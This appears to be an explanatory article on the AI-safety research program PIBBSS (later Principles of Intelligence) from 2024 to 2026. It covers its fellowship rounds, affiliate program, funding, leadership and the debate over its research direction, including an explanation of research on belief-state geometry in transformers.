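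A university post may not be a career change for people who came from universities. Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow, is now an assistant professor of philosophy. He writes that the fellowship still influences his work, a benefit one couldn't tell from his job title alone.

These careers show that PIBBSS attracts people whom good employers want and that some of them go on to work in AI safety, but not how many would have done so without the fellowship. PIBBSS selects experienced researchers who are already interested in the subject, and many of them would have found other ways into the field. The organisers called several moves counterfactual, meaning the fellowship had made the difference, but this was their own judgment. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. PIBBSS has the applications it would need for this but has published no such comparison.

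The public evidence is also selective. Ammann and Nešić listed every 2023 project, including one with no written work, but they quoted from their surveys without giving scores. The 2024 retrospective included scores from mentors but not from fellows. In both years the organisers chose the highlights. PIBBSS offered the full 2024 report to funders, who may therefore have seen better evidence than the public has.

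### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

For 2025 PIBBSS promised $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant, or to a charity they chose. The reward was cheap advertising, at about 3% of a fellow's summer stipend. PIBBSS also added a track for up to six fellows on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. It invited political scientists, anthropologists, behavioural economists and others to apply for the track, which could help correct the shortage of social science seen in 2023.

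The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for the track. In *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, the foundation gave the example of Aron Vallinder, who studied whether lasting habits of cooperation emerge among language models playing economic games. But Vallinder was a 2024 fellow, so his work is not a result of the new track. As of May 2026, Nešić's EA Forum posts included no retrospective of the 2025 round, so they contain no survey results to compare with those of 2024.

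The summer 2026 round returned to London. Principles of Intelligence raised the stipend to $4,000 a month and again offered housing support. The Centre for the Governance of AI offered £12,000 for three months in the same city, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. That stipend is larger, although the housing support narrows the gap.

The first winter round was due to run in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with about 20 fellows. They were to receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, a return flight and meals on working days. In *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), the University of Cape Town advertised another AI fellowship in the city with the same stipend. The plans again included a closing retreat. The dates suit academics in much of the Southern Hemisphere, where the long university holiday falls then. Weil, who spent his summer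 break on the fellowship while he was a law professor in New York, would have needed leave in the middle of the teaching year to attend a winter round.

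## Joint leadership, affiliates and the dispute over research direction (2024–2026)

### New leaders and a board

In June 2024 Ammann stepped down as director of PIBBSS to join ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and Nešić and Lucas Teixeira took over jointly. Ammann (2024) wrote in *New Executive Team & Board* that she had not considered leaving until the head of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme encouraged her to apply. Nešić continued to run operations, and Teixeira, who had joined about eight months earlier, took charge of research. Teixeira had a background in philosophy, anthropology and computer science and had worked as a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI safety company.

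PIBBSS also set up a board, with Ammann as president. The other members were Gabriel Weil, the law professor and former fellow; Tan Zhi Xuan, a PhD student at MIT; Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel of Timaeus; and Ben Goldhaber, who ran the shared office FAR Labs. Several of them had worked with PIBBSS for years, which helped with continuity but made the board less of an outside check.

PIBBSS had begun to change direction before the new leaders took over. In a hiring notice that April, it announced that it was putting more of its resources into research directions that its own staff found promising and moving away from general field-building. It did this mainly through the affiliate program.

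### Paying researchers for longer

PIBBSS first advertised for affiliates in October 2023. Unlike most fellows, an affiliate already understands AI risk well and pursues their own research agenda. The first affiliates were to receive $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to twelve and some prospect of a permanent post. They could work from anywhere and keep their existing research jobs. They had to write a quarterly report and attend a retreat about every three months. Staff would normally call them every two weeks to discuss their research.

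PIBBSS had six affiliates by the time of its 2024 funding proposal. One of them, Fernando Rosas, had published more than 125 papers on complex systems. He told PIBBSS that he had at first seen little in AI beyond engineers building bigger models and "poorly informed hand-wavy discussions about AI policies", and that its retreat in March 2024 changed his mind. This is one person's account, but Rosas was the kind of senior scientist PIBBSS wanted to attract, and he had not known how to enter the field on his own.

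PIBBSS started horizon scanning in 2024 to find more such people. It hired the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, the physicist Lauren Greenspan and the interpretability researcher Eric Winsor for the summer to set technical priorities for the affiliate program and begin looking for candidates. Nešić later wrote that he expected the first horizon scanning report within a month.

### Adam Shai and the geometry of belief

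The best-known work from the program came from Adam Shai, who had spent more than a decade in neuroscience, training rats and recording their brain activity. In *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), he said ChatGPT had shown him that his intuitions about how intelligence works were wrong. He began working with Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist who studied the limits of prediction.

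A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what a model has to keep track of to predict well. They generated training data from simple processes with hidden states. One process repeatedly outputs a 0, a 1 and then a random 0 or 1, as in 010011011.

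An observer who knows this rule but joins midway has to work out where in the cycle the process is. Suppose the observer considers all three positions equally likely and then sees a 1. It could be the fixed 1 or the random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer should now assign a probability of two-thirds that a random digit comes next and one-third that the cycle starts again. If another 1 follows, it must be the random digit, so a 0 comes next.

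The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. Let η be the list of probabilities the observer gives to the hidden states. Let T(x) be a table of the chances that each state emits token x and moves to each next state. After seeing x, the observer replaces η with ηT(x), divided by the sum of its entries so that the probabilities add up to one.

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The main experiment used a process called Mess3, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on data from this process. They examined its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. They used linear regression to look for a plane in this 64-dimensional space that matched the predicted beliefs, and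 they found the fractal there.

Regression can find patterns that mean little, so the team ran several checks. The fractal was absent early in training and emerged gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, all the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

The network also represented more than it needed to predict the next token. In the example above, an observer who has seen 01 knows that the next digit is random, while one who has seen 10 can't tell whether a fixed 0 or a fixed 1 is due. Both should give even odds on the next digit, but they should expect different digits after it. The team tested this with another process, which has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these states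 closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

This is strong evidence about very small systems. Mess3 has three tokens, while large language models have more than 50,000. Shai wrote in an earlier LessWrong post of the same title (2024) that the relevance to realistic settings was unknown. He added that the team had tested whether the beliefs were present in the network, but not whether the network moved between them as the theory predicts. The regression shows that researchers can read the beliefs out of the network, but not how far the network relies on them.

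Shai and Riechers founded Simplex, a research organisation, to pursue the idea. In June 2024 it ran a hackathon with PIBBSS and Apart, another AI safety group, where one of eight teams found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design. Simplex, which had received a first donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, then sought money for four more researchers. By August 2025 it had a grant from the Astera Institute.

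PIBBSS can claim part of the credit. Teixeira, a co-author of the paper, helped improve the experiments, and PIBBSS paid Shai. But Shai had started the work with a grant from elsewhere, Riechers was at MATS for part of the time, and Ammann acknowledged that their ideas were already relatively mature. PIBBSS usefully helped a promising project grow quickly, but did not originate it.

### Ryan Kidd's donation and his doubts

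In September 2024 Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000, the minimum its proposal needed to receive any money. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) described its research as mainly "blue sky", meaning basic research with a low chance of paying off and a large possible benefit. He thought it might be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected, for example if early AI systems failed to help with alignment research, or if an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new areas but its good behaviour did not. As an overall strategy, he preferred the mix of research at MATS, about half basic and half applied. But since MATS and the AI companies already did this kind of work, he saw value in an organisation that supported what they neglected.

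Kidd's other argument concerned "Connectors", his term for people who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Few employers look for Connectors, but successful ones often go on to found organisations. He thought they needed 12 to 24 months of training, while MATS lasted 10 weeks with an optional four-month extension. This argument supports the affiliate program more than the PIBBSS fellowship, which is about as short as MATS and has no standard extension. Shai fits the description of a Connector well, though he arrived with a decade of research experience.

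One commenter, James, doubted that blue-sky research would help in the difficult cases. He expected AI companies to use much easier methods that work only if AI improves gradually. If it improved suddenly, those methods would fail, and the companies would not have used the harder research anyway. Kidd replied that the speed of improvement mattered less to him than how much time was left. He thought basic research on agents would be most useful if AI progress stalled, or if people had to check alignment work done by AI. James found the need to check AI's work the most persuasive argument for this research.

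Kidd worried most that PIBBSS might be drifting from such research towards mainstream interpretability. He urged it to "embrace the weird" while keeping high academic standards. He also doubted that its way of selecting applicants was the best, though he had not examined it. He asked PIBBSS to publish how it chose people and research so that others could comment.

### The replies on theory and experiment

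Ammann, by then on the board, confirmed that PIBBSS's thinking had changed. After two years she "wasn't entirely happy" with its concrete research results. She had seen many attractive theories come to nothing because nobody had turned them into predictions about a real system. She still wanted ambitious theory, but with experiments to show which ideas were making progress. She also wanted PIBBSS to develop very early ideas until they had enough evidence to attract support elsewhere.

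For the fellowship, she favoured giving 10–15% of places to people doing machine-learning experiments and said she would start to worry above 20%. Joseph, an interpretability researcher who had recently mentored for PIBBSS, suggested 10–20%, with about half of those places going to interpretability. He argued that PIBBSS accepted people whom more selective programs would miss, and that they might bring unusual ideas to interpretability too.

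Teixeira defended experiments on different grounds. Nobody can yet study superintelligent AI, so researchers have to learn from proxies, existing systems that resemble it in some respects. Current AI models are arguably better proxies than brains or ant colonies, but researchers go wrong if they forget that these models are only proxies. Teixeira therefore preferred quick experiments on current models to the older approach of starting with philosophy, turning it into mathematics and only then building something.

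Adam Scholl, another commenter, objected that important new sciences had rarely begun this way. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying their work depended on "immediate feedback loops with present day" systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit such people. Teixeira said it would, and thought that Carnot and Shannon must have benefited from the industry of their day. This is plausible, since Carnot studied steam engines and Shannon worked for a telephone company, but it shows only that they knew practical systems well, not that they relied on quick feedback, which was what Scholl had asked about. Teixeira did not discuss Darwin, the hardest of the three cases because he gathered evidence for decades before publishing his theory.

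Teixeira also explained that the affiliate program followed its staff's research tastes quite closely. The fellowship was deliberately more varied, and its mentors made the final choices. This answered Kidd's worry as it applied to the fellowship, where Ammann had also suggested a limit. Neither Ammann nor Teixeira suggested one for the affiliates, whose work was more likely to follow the leadership's interest in current models.

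### How PIBBSS chose people

On the question about selection, Nešić said that a group of board members, alumni, mentors and other people who knew PIBBSS well judged fellowship applications and trial research proposals before the interviews. As more people applied, PIBBSS raised its standards, so the number who passed the first stage had stayed the same for two years. He said the system worked at the fellowship's current size but would need to become "more robust" if the fellowship grew, and that PIBBSS had not decided whether it should.

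Affiliates needed a strong research record. PIBBSS had very few positions to offer, so it relied on personal recommendations and a few public application rounds. Relying on recommendations saves time but favours people the network already knows, which is awkward for an organisation that wants to bring in outsiders. Horizon scanning could correct for this if staff searched well beyond their own contacts.

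Nešić's reply only partly met Kidd's request. It described the selection steps but gave neither the criteria for scoring applicants nor evidence that the process picked the right ones. Clem von Stengel, who had run that summer's fellowship, agreed with Kidd that publishing these methods and asking for comments was important, but did not think PIBBSS did it very well. Von Stengel also wanted comments from academics outside AI safety.

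Nešić's comment about the need for more philosophers suggests that he put more weight on philosophy than Teixeira did, though he did not say in this exchange which research he would favour. He also wanted organisations to work on gradual disempowerment, the risk that people lose influence over their economies and governments bit by bit as AI takes over more decisions. He was unsure what this work would look like, but thought it "definitely impactful" and probably at least somewhat tractable. Both subjects suit the philosophers and social scientists whom PIBBSS set out to recruit.

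### Six months of money for years of research

PIBBSS gave donors three possible budgets in 2024.

| Budget | Period | Cost per month | Average technical staff | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 12 months | $100,000 | 4 | 10 |
| $3 million | 18 months | About $167,000 | 7 | 20 |
| $5.1 million | 24 months | $212,500 | 8 | 20 in each of two years |

At the middle rate, Kidd's $25,000 would last four or five days. According to the proposal, about $20,000 would pay for a month of continued operation. That is a fifth of the monthly cost under the smallest budget, so it presumably covered core operations without most of the researchers.

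The estimated cost of an extra fellow also varied, from $30,000 in the proposal to about $20,000 in Nešić's comment to donors. He based his figure on the previous year's costs, while PIBBSS had warned that the proposal's figures were approximate and might be too high. For a group of 20, the difference comes to about $200,000.

An affiliate cost about $50,000 for six months, up from the $35,000 that PIBBSS had quoted before the first round. Supporting one person for the 12 to 24 months that Kidd thought a Connector needed would therefore cost $100,000 to $200,000, and PIBBSS rarely had enough money in hand to promise that. In the same comment to donors, Nešić wrote that PIBBSS would run out of money in about six months. Gavin Leech, a donor who had volunteered on its admissions team, later observed that it usually had less than a year's money despite backing research that takes a long time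 to produce results.

Short grants make it hard for PIBBSS to hire the people it most wants. An established academic takes a large risk by leaving a secure job for a six-month contract, and the organisation can't promise an extension before it has the next grant. In the first affiliate round, PIBBSS wanted to make at least two more offers but lacked the money. Short grants also favour projects that can show results before the next application over slow theoretical work.

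PIBBSS depended on a few funders. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for a summer fellowship. Austin Chen of Manifund put the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 support at $186,000 after a quick search. By early 2026, Principles of Intelligence also listed the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation as funders. Kidd thought a move into interpretability might bring in more money, though he wrote that large funders were turning away from it. Funding pressure may have prompted the change of direction, but there is no good evidence that it did, and Ammann and Teixeira gave scientific reasons for the change.

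### Principles of Intelligence in 2026

By December 2025 PIBBSS had become Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. In the April 2024 hiring notice, it had said it expected to change its name to reflect its "evolving scope" as it moved from general field-building to its own research. The new name also drops the mention of biological and social systems, which fits its work, now mostly on artificial systems.

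In spring 2026 Principles of Intelligence advertised for engineers and scientists to join a research division called Ambitious Mech Interp (mechanistic interpretability). Some would help finish papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and others would stay permanently. Their subjects included sparse autoencoders, which Matthew Clarke had studied as a fellow, and new kinds of network designed to be easier to understand. In its 2024 proposal, PIBBSS had criticised interpretability researchers for relying on the labels they gave to features and for doing too little to rule out chance patterns. The new division could try to avoid these faults, but many others were already working in the area.

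As part of its less conventional work, Principles of Intelligence offered postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, for research on the mathematical foundations of interpretability. Candidates could study neural networks using renormalisation, a method from physics that relates a system's fine details to its large-scale behaviour. The posts paid 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year for two years, which is four times as long as an affiliate's first contract and, by Kidd's estimate, long enough to train a Connector.

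Greenspan, one of the researchers hired for horizon scanning in 2024, was a contact for *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, a physics workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 2026. The organisers invited physicists, neuroscientists and computer scientists for five days of talks and discussion. The speakers included Haim Sompolinsky of Harvard and the Hebrew University. The workshop followed an earlier one in October 2025.

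Nešić still described himself as director of operations in May 2026. It is less clear whether Teixeira still led the research, because the advertisements for the new division did not name its head. The organisation was also looking for a director to run the fellowship from start to finish.

Kidd's fear largely came true for the organisation's own research. Its new division, postdocs and physics workshop all dealt with interpretability, and the work on sparse autoencoders was close to the mainstream. The division's advertised topics did not include philosophy or gradual disempowerment, the subjects Nešić had singled out. The physics and mathematics were more unusual, however, and Kidd had praised Shai's work, which is also a form of interpretability.

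The three-month fellowship stayed open to a wider range of ideas than the longer-term jobs, which had mostly gone to interpretability researchers. After the 2024 round, PIBBSS planned to restore a better balance of research directions, and in 2025 it added the track on cooperative AI. For 2026 it still invited economists, political theorists and evolutionary biologists. In a January 2026 LessWrong post, Vanessa Kosoy sought people to mentor through the program. PIBBSS had classed her highly mathematical approach to alignment as pure theory.
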